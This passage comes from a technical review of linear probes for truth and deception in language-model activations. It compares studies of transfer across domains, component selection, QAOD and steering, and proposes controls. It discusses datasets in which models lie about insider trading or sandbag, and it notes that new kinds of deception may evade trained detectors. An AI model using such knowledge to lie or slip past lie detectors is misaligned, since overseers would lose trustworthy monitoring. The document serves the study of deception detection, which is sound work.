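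The penalty discourages the opposite extreme, in which each domain has its own subspace. It counts each subspace once, however many domains use it, so the penalty for explaining perfect scores in ten domains is ten times as large with ten private subspaces as with one shared subspace. Together, the two assumptions push the fit towards groups of intermediate size.

The model also gives contradictory results when scores are near the maximum. A probe for definitional truth has an AUROC of about 1 on its own domain, both before and after the erasure of empirical truth. The formulas then imply that it relies on none of the subspaces the two domains share. But its original AUROC on empirical truth was 0.99, which requires a reliance of 0.49 on those same subspaces. The contradiction arises because AUROC can't exceed 1, however many useful directions a probe has, and because the model holds each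 probe's reliance fixed, although the researchers retrained the probes after the erasure.

Finally, the fit has far more unknowns than measurements. Ten domains form 1,023 possible groups, with 5,120 reliances between them, while ten probes tested on ten domains before and after five erasures provide at most 600 AUROCs. Many solutions could fit about equally well, and the penalty determines which one is selected. The fit is a compact description of the transfer results, but I would not interpret its capacities as numbers of dimensions in Llama.

 

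### Testing the spectrum hypothesis

The capacity model also seems to conflict with Stratified INLP, which presents directions at both ends of the spectrum, because it assigns very little capacity to those ends. The two can be reconciled because INLP searches for directions along which a classifier succeeds, whereas the capacity model is meant to divide the representation into separate parts.

Directions of every generality are easy to find in the INLP sense. Let $\delta_d = t + f_d$ be the truth vector of domain $d$. If the vectors of the ten domains are linearly independent, then for any group of domains there is a direction $w$ with

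$$w \cdot \delta_d = 1 \text{ inside the group}, \qquad w \cdot \delta_d = 0 \text{ outside it}.$$

This holds even if $t$ is zero. When the cues are perpendicular, the sum of any three domains' cues is a direction that works in those three domains and is at chance in the other seven. Noise limits this in practice, because separating two domains with nearly parallel truth vectors requires large weights, which amplify the noise. But in a space with 8,192 dimensions, the claim that general, intermediate and specific directions exist is weak, and both the shared-feature and the better-fitting explanation predict it.

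The hypothesis is more useful as a correction to other arguments. Domains can share a common direction even when probes transfer poorly between them, and can still have their own cues when probes transfer well. The erasure results support the second point well because they reveal separate cues in truth types whose probes transfer almost perfectly to one another.

It is still unclear whether the most general directions reflect a common feature. When discussing why a general direction failed to steer the model, the researchers suggest that such directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones. They also warn that new types of deception may evade even a detector trained on many domains, as we would expect if its direction covered only those domains.

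## Selecting the components that transfer

Erasure removes only the nuisances that a researcher has named. The reverse strategy is to keep a small set of directions, discard everything else, and train the probe only on what remains. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the probe receives the $k$ numbers $U^\top a$ and its score is

$$w\cdot(U^\top a) + b = (Uw)\cdot a + b.$$

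A probe fitted on the selected components is still an ordinary linear probe on the full activation. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out, for principal components, that the projection adds nothing at test time. It only confines the probe's direction to the span of the chosen components during fitting, which leaves $k+1$ parameters to learn instead of several thousand. A selected probe may therefore transfer better just because it has less freedom to fit noise.

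### A greedy search with target labels

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-playing scenarios that give the model a chance to lie, and tested them on three other deception datasets. In the first, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report that it used insider information. In the second, it has already hidden this and has to confirm that it did not use insider information. The third covers sandbagging. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones, which left only 231 for training, 172 of them deceptive.

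They averaged the layer-15 activations over each reply and standardised every entry using the training data. They then computed the principal components of the training activations and kept the 100 with the most variance. The role-playing probe, a logistic regression trained on the full activations, had an AUROC of 0.706 on insider-trading reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets themselves, using only the 100 components, had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95. So the components contain the information needed to classify the new datasets, but the role-playing probe weights them badly for that task.

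Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better subset:

1. Start with no components.
2. For each unused component, train a probe on the role-playing replies using that component and those already selected. Measure its AUROC on labelled replies from the target dataset.
3. Add the component that raises AUROC most, and repeat until no component adds more than 0.001.

The target labels determine which components the probe uses, and the weights come from the role-playing data. Yoo and Skapars ran the search on four fifths of each target dataset and scored the probe on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports, with 15 components on average, and to 0.832 on sandbagging, with 14. On the confirmations, where there was little room for improvement, the search stopped at about 8 components.

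Simpler rules did not find equally good subsets. Taking the same number of components in order of variance matched the greedy search only on the confirmations. This control has as many free parameters as the greedy probe, so reduced overfitting alone cannot explain the other two gains. Ranking components by their weight in the role-playing probe transferred about as well as using the full activation. Ranking them by their weight in a probe trained on the target data worked well on the reports but did worse than chance on sandbagging.

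### Matching signs

The final probe learns its weights from role-playing, which can explain the sandbagging result even though those components separate honest from deceptive replies in the sandbagging dataset. If deceptive replies have high values on a component in one dataset and low values in the other, the probe's weight on that component has the wrong sign for sandbagging. The greedy search can avoid such components because it measures how each one affects the target score.

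The search can succeed even if the two datasets have no deception feature in common. Suppose there are 100 independent components, each with noise of standard deviation 1. On each component, deceptive replies average 0.2 above or below zero, and honest replies average 0.2 on the other side. The training and new datasets have the same sign on exactly half of the components, so their deception vectors are perpendicular. The table gives the AUROC of a difference-in-means probe.

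| Components used | Training dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 14 with matching signs | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All 50 with matching signs | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Cross-validation does not reveal the problem, because a component's sign is the same in every part of the target dataset. Either shared features or better fitting could therefore explain the greedy result.

If a shared feature caused the gains, we might expect searches on different targets to select many of the same components. The appendix lists 13 components for the reports, 7 for the confirmations and 15 for sandbagging. Five components appear in two of the lists, compared with about four expected for random lists of the same lengths. The two insider-trading lists have no components in common, even though the scenarios are closely related. These results give little reason to think that the searches found one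 transferable subspace, but they don't rule it out, since several subsets may work about equally well.

### An oracle and a usable method

Yoo and Skapars describe the greedy score as an upper bound on transfer, not an unbiased estimate of it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a study of image classifiers, calls this kind of choice oracle selection because it uses labels from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark, and they consider a method incomplete if it has no selection rule of its own. When they report oracle results for comparison, they allow each algorithm 20 evaluations on the test domain, whereas a greedy search that selects 14 of 100 components takes about 1,400.

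Yoo and Skapars also ran a separate search for each target. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that oracle selection leaks less information about the test data when the same choice must be used for several test domains. Searching for a single subset that works on all three targets would similarly make the greedy result more informative, because such a subset would be harder to find by matching signs.

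A usable version of the search would rely on several labelled training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe leaving out one training domain at a time and choosing the settings that do best on average on the domains left out. Yoo and Skapars had four labelled datasets, so they could have chosen components on two of the targets and tested them on the third.

### Choosing components by description

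Yoo and Skapars instead looked for a rule that needs no target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave the language model GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to components that reflected surface cues or task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs.

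A probe trained on these 19 components had an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, which closes 78% of the gap between the full activation (0.706) and the greedy search (0.929). On sandbagging, its AUROC was 0.662, compared with 0.606 for the full activation, which closes 25% of the corresponding gap. With 621 replies, each sandbagging AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so this gain is not much larger than the sampling error. On the confirmations, the probe did about as well as one trained on the full activation.

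The 19 components also did better than the 19 with the most variance and better than the 81 rejected ones. Neither control rules out the possibility that the leading components transfer badly and almost any set without them would do better. Ten of the 15 components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe are among the first 12 by variance, while the greedy lists contain very few of these. The high-variance control consists of leading components, and the rejected set includes several components that the role-playing probe relies on most. Random sets of 19 components would be a better comparison. *HARP* (2025), which detects false answers from what it calls a reasoning subspace, included such a control and found that a random projection did significantly worse.

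One highly rated component is described as contrasting denial and deflection with detailed answers, and another as picking up hedging and defensive public-relations language. A trader who conceals insider trading will probably also deny or deflect, so a probe for this style could transfer from role-playing without detecting whether the model represents its statement as false. GPT-5-mini's output included the caveat that honest speakers also deny things. One component that appeared in the greedy lists for both the reports and sandbagging mainly separated talk of medical leave from project updates. It was rated only 3 and has no obvious connection to deception in general.

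These descriptions summarise 16 examples per component. Yoo and Skapars did not change the components while the model was running, so they have no causal evidence that the model uses them as described. All of their results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset. They took the layer from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where it had the highest AUROC across domains. Those domains included insider trading and sandbagging, so even the selection by description was not completely independent of the targets.

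An earlier test of the same idea gave smaller gains. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the outputs of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For three tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, one language model described the eight leading features and another, o1, ranked them by relevance, with instructions to rank features lower if they seemed spurious given the change in the data. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the loss from the change in the data.

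Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a correct description does not guarantee transfer. For detecting the phrase "living room", o1's first choice was a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A judge that reads only training examples could not detect this failure.

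### Question-answer orthogonal decomposition

Yoo and Skapars use the same components for every reply. In question-answer orthogonal decomposition (QAOD), published in May 2026, the projection is different for each question. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, developed it to detect a model's wrong answers. They record one activation at the last token of the question, $h_Q$, and one at the last token of the answer, $h_A$. They then remove from the answer's activation the part that points along the question's:

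$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q$$

In the additive model, suppose the question's activation is just the domain offset $m_d$ and the answer's is $m_d + y\,(t+f_d) + e$. The projection then removes $m_d$, as centring does, but without using the new dataset's mean. Like topic erasure, it also deletes any part of $f_d$ or $t$ that points along $m_d$. Real question activations vary within a domain, so the projection deletes a slightly different direction for each question.

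Yao and colleagues select 15 layers, with a penalty that discourages choosing similar ones, and within each layer they select the entries that best separate right from wrong answers. A neural network with two hidden layers then classifies the selected entries. Because this network is not a linear probe, the method does not yield a truth direction.

They trained the detector on three of the question sets that Azizian and colleagues used (TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ) and tested it on a fourth, BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions. Transfer to BioASQ is hard, since the biology probes in Azizian and colleagues' study were largely isolated. The table compares QAOD with the answer-only neural network of Azaria and Mitchell. The last column shows how well that network does when it is trained on BioASQ itself.

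| Model | Answer only, transferred | QAOD, transferred | Answer only, trained on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.757 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.832 |

QAOD's AUROC is 0.13 to 0.21 higher than the transferred answer-only probe's, but these results come from one random seed. When Yao and colleagues repeated the test with five seeds on the two Qwen models, the average gain was 0.26 on the smaller model but only 0.04 on the larger one. The answer-only probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of nearly 0.05 across seeds, while QAOD's hardly varied.

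The projection accounts for only part of the gain in the table. When Yao and colleagues applied their selection of layers and entries to the answer's activation without projecting anything out, AUROC on BioASQ was 0.661 for Qwen3-14B and 0.724 for the larger model. The projection therefore added about 11 of the 21 points gained on the smaller model and 5 of the 14 on the larger one, and the rest came from other differences between the detectors. Projecting out a random direction did not help, which suggests that the question's direction matters.

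Yao and colleagues also measured how strongly the activations align with the domain, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the selected layers and entries of Qwen3-14B, projection reduced this alignment from 0.202 to 0.109 for the answer's activation. The alignment with correctness barely changed, from 0.069 to 0.072. The method therefore removes much, but not all, of the difference between domains.

### Truth or relevance to the question

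An answer such as "Chicago" is true or false only as a response to a question, so a detector of wrong answers has to use the relationship between the two. Relevance is part of what makes an answer correct, but a relevant answer can still be wrong, and a detector that only identifies irrelevant answers would miss these errors.

The signal might not depend much on the answer. In the same set of tests, a probe that used only the question's activation had an AUROC of 0.711 on BioASQ for Qwen3-14B and 0.730 for the larger model. QAOD scored 6 and 4 points higher, respectively. The model computes the question's activation before it produces the answer, so the probe can only predict whether the model is likely to get the question right. Much of what transfers to BioASQ could therefore be information about how difficult the question is for the model. The projection does not rule this out, because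 it deletes only one direction, and the answer's activation may contain information about the question in many others.

Some of that information is unrelated to the model's own knowledge. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave only the questions to a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. A classifier trained on the encoder's output reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the dataset, when predicting whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier could use cues such as the subject area or whether the question offers two options. On the ParaRel dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test questions came from new subject areas, while that of a probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The hidden states seem to contain some information about the model's knowledge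 that transfers between subjects, though less than the original scores suggest. Running the small encoder on BioASQ would show how much of QAOD's performance such cues can explain.

Relevant but wrong answers test more directly whether a detector tracks truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's factual errors into two kinds. In an associated error, the model relies on a strong but misleading link to the subject, as when it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In an unassociated error, the answer depends little on the subject. The researchers distinguished the two by blocking information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

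Probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but reached only 0.69 on associated errors. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. Llama's 0.69 is still above chance, and the probability it assigned to its answer scored only 0.49 on the same errors, so the activations may contain a weak truth signal beyond the model's confidence.

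This weakness may not show up in ordinary test scores, because only 16% of Llama's errors were associated. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.50 on associated ones would still score 0.86 overall. For well-known subjects, the share of associated errors was higher, at nearly 30%. Yao and colleagues did not report results for the two kinds separately, so QAOD's transfer to BioASQ could come mostly from detecting unassociated errors.

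## Testing for a shared truth feature against a better-fitted classifier

Suppose four domains have nothing in common. Activations have four entries, there are no offsets, and each domain marks truth in an entry of its own:

$$f_1 = (1,0,0,0),\quad f_2 = (0,1,0,0),\quad f_3 = (0,0,1,0),\quad f_4 = (0,0,0,1)$$

A true statement in domain $d$ lies at $f_d$ and a false one at $-f_d$. The sum of the four cues, $w = (1,1,1,1)$, scores every true statement at 1 and every false one at −1, so a single linear probe classifies all four domains perfectly. Its cosine similarity with each cue is 0.5, even though the cues are orthogonal to each other. If we leave out the fourth domain, the sum becomes $(1,1,1,0)$, which still classifies the other three domains perfectly but scores every statement in the fourth at 0.

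High accuracy after pooled training therefore does not establish a shared feature. Nor does a pooled direction that resembles the direction from each domain. With $K$ perpendicular cues of equal length, the cosine between their sum and any one of them is $1/\sqrt{K}$, and a measured cosine should be compared with this value instead of zero. If every pair of cues has cosine $c$, the expected value is

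$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}}.$$

For four domains, a genuine overlap of $c = 0.25$ raises the figure only from 0.5 to 0.66.

### Predictions under five tests

The table lists what each explanation predicts when a probe seems to work across domains.

| Test | Shared feature | Combination of unrelated cues | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to an unlike domain left out of training | Above chance in each such domain | Chance, unless cues happen to overlap | A common cue, such as plausibility or an instruction to lie |
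| Adding training domains | Each held-out domain gains gradually | A held-out domain gains when its own cue enters the training data | Averages over domains hide the difference |
| Removing equally many random directions | Transfer improves only when the nuisance directions go | No gain on held-out domains, or the same gain from random removal | Random directions may contain almost no variance |
| Baseline that sees only the wording | Probe far above the baseline on a held-out domain | Baseline close to the probe, if the cues are in the words | Cues that require knowledge |
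| Intervention with a direction from another domain | The model's answers change | The answers stay the same | Directions that act on plausibility or on the answer word |

### Transfer to unlike domains

A held-out domain is most informative when it has little in common with the training domains. Bürger and colleagues' probe, TTPD, was about 94% accurate on unseen topics. This rules out cues tied to a single topic, but all six topics consisted of short factual sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred across a larger change, from number comparisons to Spanish translations, with all three of their training methods.

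Plausibility could still explain that result. In the translation dataset, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement, and probes trained only to recognise likely text classified the translations accurately. A number-comparison probe that responded to plausibility would therefore also have transferred to the translations.

A second transfer result is harder to explain by saying that the probes detect plausible text. The difference-in-means probes were trained on city statements and their negations. Plausibility is a poor guide to truth in this data because it goes with truth in one half and against it in the other. The probes were then tested on negated translations, where truth and probability correlate at −0.89, so a probe for plausible text would have ranked the statements roughly backwards. They labelled 96% of the statements correctly in the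 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one. However, Marks and Tegmark report that the same training data gave poor results overall in the larger model, and they could not explain why.

A test for a shared truth feature should change the format of the examples as well as their subject matter. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on one kind of fact and tested it on two others, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. All six transfers between the three domains had an AUROC of 1.000. But the same template produced the lies in every domain, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. It proposes training on one format of deception and testing on another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can also struggle when applied to a chat.

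An instruction can have the same effect as a template. When a model follows an instruction to answer honestly, the correct answer is also the requested one, so a probe trained on such text could track either truth or compliance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) separated the two with a game in which complying sometimes means answering falsely. Probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not rank the model's actual lies consistently. The paper recommends training on both compliant and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist, and scoring one fixed direction in every condition. A probe refitted in each condition can learn a different cue each time.

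### Adding domains

If a shared vector $t$ exists, adding dissimilar training domains should steadily improve transfer, because the cues specific to each domain average out. In the earlier examples, where $t$ has length 1 and each domain's cue has length 3, AUROC on a new domain rises from 0.67 with one training domain to 0.84 with nine. It would reach 0.90 with 41 and approach a limit of 0.92 as more were added.

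The average can also rise if $t$ does not exist. Suppose there is no shared feature, and each domain has one of only ten cues, all equally common. With one training domain, a new domain has a one in ten chance of having the same cue. The AUROC is about 1.00 if it does and 0.50 if it does not, which averages to 0.55. With very many training domains, the probe weights all ten cues equally and reaches 0.91 on any new domain. The average therefore rises towards almost the same level as with a shared feature.

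Researchers can distinguish a shared truth feature from a collection of separate cues by plotting one curve per held-out domain and varying the order in which they add training domains. If the feature is shared, each held-out domain improves a little whenever a dissimilar domain is added to the training data. If the classifier relies on separate cues, a held-out domain stays at chance (0.50) until a training domain with the same cue is added, and then jumps. The improvement that Liu and colleagues obtained with 41 datasets is an average over eight test datasets, so it fits either account.

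### Removing random directions

When removing topic directions improves a probe, the gain may come from having fewer dimensions to overfit. Removing the same number of random directions tests this, but the result depends on how those directions are chosen. Twenty directions drawn uniformly from a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average only 0.5% of a vector's squared length. Removing them changes very little, so almost any other removal will look effective by comparison.

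A better control shuffles the dataset labels among the statements and repeats the whole procedure. The means of the shuffled groups differ only through sampling noise, which is largest in the directions where the activations vary most, so the resulting directions lie in the part of the space that the activations occupy. Some methods, such as the oracle selection of Yoo and Skapars, keep components instead of removing them. The matching control for these methods keeps the same number of components, chosen at random.

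Beating this control shows that the topic directions mattered, but it does not show that the classifier uses a shared feature. Removing a strong nuisance helps a classifier that combines four unrelated cues just as it helps one that uses $t$. A gain on a domain used neither to fit the projection nor to train the probe would favour a shared feature, provided the shuffled version gives no comparable gain.

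### Baselines that see only the wording

A classifier with no access to the model can show how much of a probe's score comes from the text itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) applied this idea to four well-known probing studies, including Marks and Tegmark's. For the truth datasets, Garg described each statement by its words, pairs of neighbouring words and sequences of two to four characters. He trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on these features in one dataset, chose one using part of the training data, and tested it unchanged on the other dataset. The table compares its accuracy with that of Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probes.

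| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the wording-only classifier performs at chance while the probes are almost perfect, so surface wording does not explain the probes' transfer. Garg expresses the probe's advantage as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that it achieves. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the first row, this share is $(0.99 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.98$.

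The baseline is also useful where it scores below chance. A phrase such as "than fifty" tends to appear in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" ones, so a classifier that learns this pattern from one dataset gets the other completely wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model does nearly as badly. Its direction may mostly encode whether the first number is bigger, which the model could do without representing truth. The probe on the larger model scores close to chance, even though Marks and Tegmark's plots show true and false statements of both kinds separating along a common direction in that model.

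Testing within a dataset can be even less informative. On statements from the same number-comparison dataset, the wording-only classifier was 99% accurate for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than", so a probe could barely do better. But on city statements, the classifier was 46% accurate. The same problem affects probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation, which Garg also examined. They were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier using only the words was 92% to 98% accurate.

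Word and character counts are a weak baseline, and Garg notes that a richer one might score higher. A classifier trained on these counts cannot learn that Paris is more likely to be in France than in Japan unless the pair appears in its training data. The baseline therefore controls for cues like the word "not", but not for plausibility. Two stronger baselines would control for some of the effect of plausibility: a classifier built on a small text encoder, which Seo and colleagues used to predict errors, and the probability that the model itself assigns to the statement. The five truth types in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* would be a good test for all three baselines, because "not" often marks a falsehood in four of them.

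### Intervening with a direction from another domain

We can test whether a direction affects the model's behavior by changing the activations along it and observing the model's answers. A pooled direction can also pass this test without a shared feature. In the example with four unrelated cues, suppose the model's answer in each domain depends only on that domain's entry. Adding $(2,2,2,2)$ to the activations for a false statement moves the relevant entry from −1 to 1 and flips the answer in every domain. Adding $(2,2,2,0)$, from a probe that never saw the fourth domain, leaves the answers in that domain unchanged. Intervention tests therefore need a held-out domain, as classification tests do.

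In 2023, Marks and Tegmark ran such a test on LLaMA-2 models. Their prompt contained two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for the model to label. They took directions from other datasets and added them to the activations at the end of the third statement. The length of each direction was such that, by the probe's own score, it turned an average false statement into an average true one. They then computed

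$$\frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}},$$

where $PD$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The superscript marks whether the statements were true ($+$) or false ($-$), and the asterisk marks the result after the intervention. As before, 0 means no effect and 1 a complete switch. For the opposite change, they subtracted the direction from true statements. The table gives the results for difference-in-means directions.

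| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely nonfactual text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

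Directions from cities and numbers changed how the models labelled Spanish translations, as expected if the domains share a feature that the models use. The last row weakens this evidence, because a direction for likely text, learned without truth labels, also had a large effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it made false statements look true as effectively as the number directions did. But it was much worse at making true statements look false (0.27, compared with at least 1.01), and plausibility alone does not explain this gap. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likely-text direction works because truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation is negative, would help separate the effects of truth and probability.

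The two number rows for the 13-billion-parameter model are also puzzling. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations but reduced the effect of its direction from 0.71 to 0.26. In the additive model, the "larger than" direction is $t + f$ and the combined direction is roughly $t$, because the cue $f$ reverses between the two datasets, so both should move $t by the same amount. Either the cue for comparing numbers somehow affects the labelling of Spanish words, or the additive model is wrong here.

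An intervention can also act on the answer itself. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) searched Qwen and Gemma models for up to five perpendicular directions that control the answers to simple factual statements. The directions were trained so that adding them makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing them makes it answer "No" to true ones, while changing its responses to unrelated instructions as little as possible. The researchers then tested random mixtures of the five directions. Removing a mixture made 97% to 100% of the truthful answers untruthful in the three larger models, but only 65% and 27% in the two smaller ones.

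Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger models represent truth in several dimensions. However, a direction that only made "Yes" more likely would also satisfy the training objective. They could check this with prompts in which the right response to a true statement is "No". If the directions represent truth, adding one should make "No" more likely on these prompts.

### Steering with general and specific directions

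*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared the causal effects of general and domain-specific directions in Llama-8B. The researchers applied Stratified INLP to their truth types, sycophantic lies and factual datasets from earlier work, which gave them one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones to test. The test set was 1,024 factual questions with verified answers from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer $a^{+}$ with a wrong answer $a^{-}$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

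$$\log P(a^{+}\mid q) - \log P(a^{-}\mid q)$$

for each question $q$, before and after adding a multiple of the direction to the output of one component in layer 15.

The domain-specific directions raised this preference for the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio between the two probabilities therefore rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. The effects were larger when the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and minimal when it had preferred the wrong one. The domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

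The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific directions, and that only the domain-specific directions influence the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. Alternatively, they suggest that the test may have favoured the domain-specific directions. SimpleQA measures factual knowledge and so resembles most of the domain-specific training data, whereas the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy.

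The results fit the second reading somewhat better, because the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the preference for correct answers even more than the general one did. The experiment does not test the superposition reading directly. The specific directions from Stratified INLP are perpendicular to the general one, so they cannot add up to it. If the general direction is a superposition, it must combine the original domain cues, which the researchers did not steer with. A general direction trained only on factual domains would show how much of the harm came from sycophancy.

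The effects are also small, and the researchers do not report the effect of a random direction of the same length. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of a 0.05 or 0.07 change is related to truth.

### Whether the model must use a feature

The steering result counts against a shared truth feature only if a feature must influence the model's behaviour to count as represented. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* defines truth directions by what a probe can read from the activations, whether or not the model uses them. By that definition, the sum of four unrelated cues is a general truth direction. Both explanations of an improved probe then imply that a general truth direction exists, but they predict different results in a fifth domain.

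Requiring that the model use the feature would exclude the sum of cues, since in that example the model reads each entry separately and never computes their total. But the requirement is hard to apply, because a model might represent truth in a way that affects its later text but not the answer the researcher measures. An intervention can also fail because it acts at the wrong layer or token. Failure to steer is therefore weak evidence against a shared feature. Successful steering with a direction from a dissimilar domain is fairly strong evidence for one, provided that plausibility and the choice of answer word cannot explain the result.

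A direction used for lie detection must remain accurate on new kinds of lie, but the model does not have to act on it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases in which detecting deception and controlling it do not go together. Still, evidence that the model uses the direction would give some reason to expect a detector to keep working. If the model uses one signal to handle truth in many domains, a new domain is more likely to involve that signal than one of several unrelated cues.

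### How a shared feature could arise

The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues shows why training might produce a truth feature at all. Each training text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct can therefore predict the second one better. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving is

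$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per text. This is 1 bit if half the texts are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even with 99.9% true texts, the model learned to separate true from false linearly, though it took longer.

The mechanism compares what the model remembers with what it reads. Let $g(x)$ be the attribute that the model has memorised for subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject that attribute $y$ belongs to. With $e$ for input vectors, $u$ for output vectors and positive coefficients $c_1$ to $c_4$, a token that attends to both $x$ and $y$ receives

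$$\left(c_1\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - c_2\, e_x\right) + \left(c_3\, u_{g(x)} - c_4\, u_y\right).$$

The terms largely cancel if the statement is true, because then $y = g(x)$, but not if it is false. Layer normalisation then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length, which enlarges the rest of the activation when the terms cancel. This makes true and false statements linearly separable and the next prediction more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, no linear separator exists at the first attribute without the rescaling.

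Real models show some of the expected behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of a correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. But the experiment only covered which language a person speaks, so it does not test whether the same direction works for other kinds of facts.

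The theory has the same gap, because the toy data contain only one kind of relation. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on natural sentences, but they used one relation at a time and leave generalisation between relations to future work. A match between memory and text could produce the same signal for capitals, languages and birthplaces, which would be a shared vector $t$. Alternatively, the model could learn a separate signal for each relation, which would produce only the domain-specific vectors $f_d$.

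Training models on two corpora, each covering several relations, could distinguish these outcomes. In the first corpus, a false statement about a capital would make a false statement about a birthplace more likely. In the second, false statements would cluster only within each relation. Combining truth signals across relations would therefore help a model predict text only in the first corpus. If a truth direction learned from capitals transferred to birthplaces only after training on that corpus, this would show that a shared feature can arise because it helps prediction.
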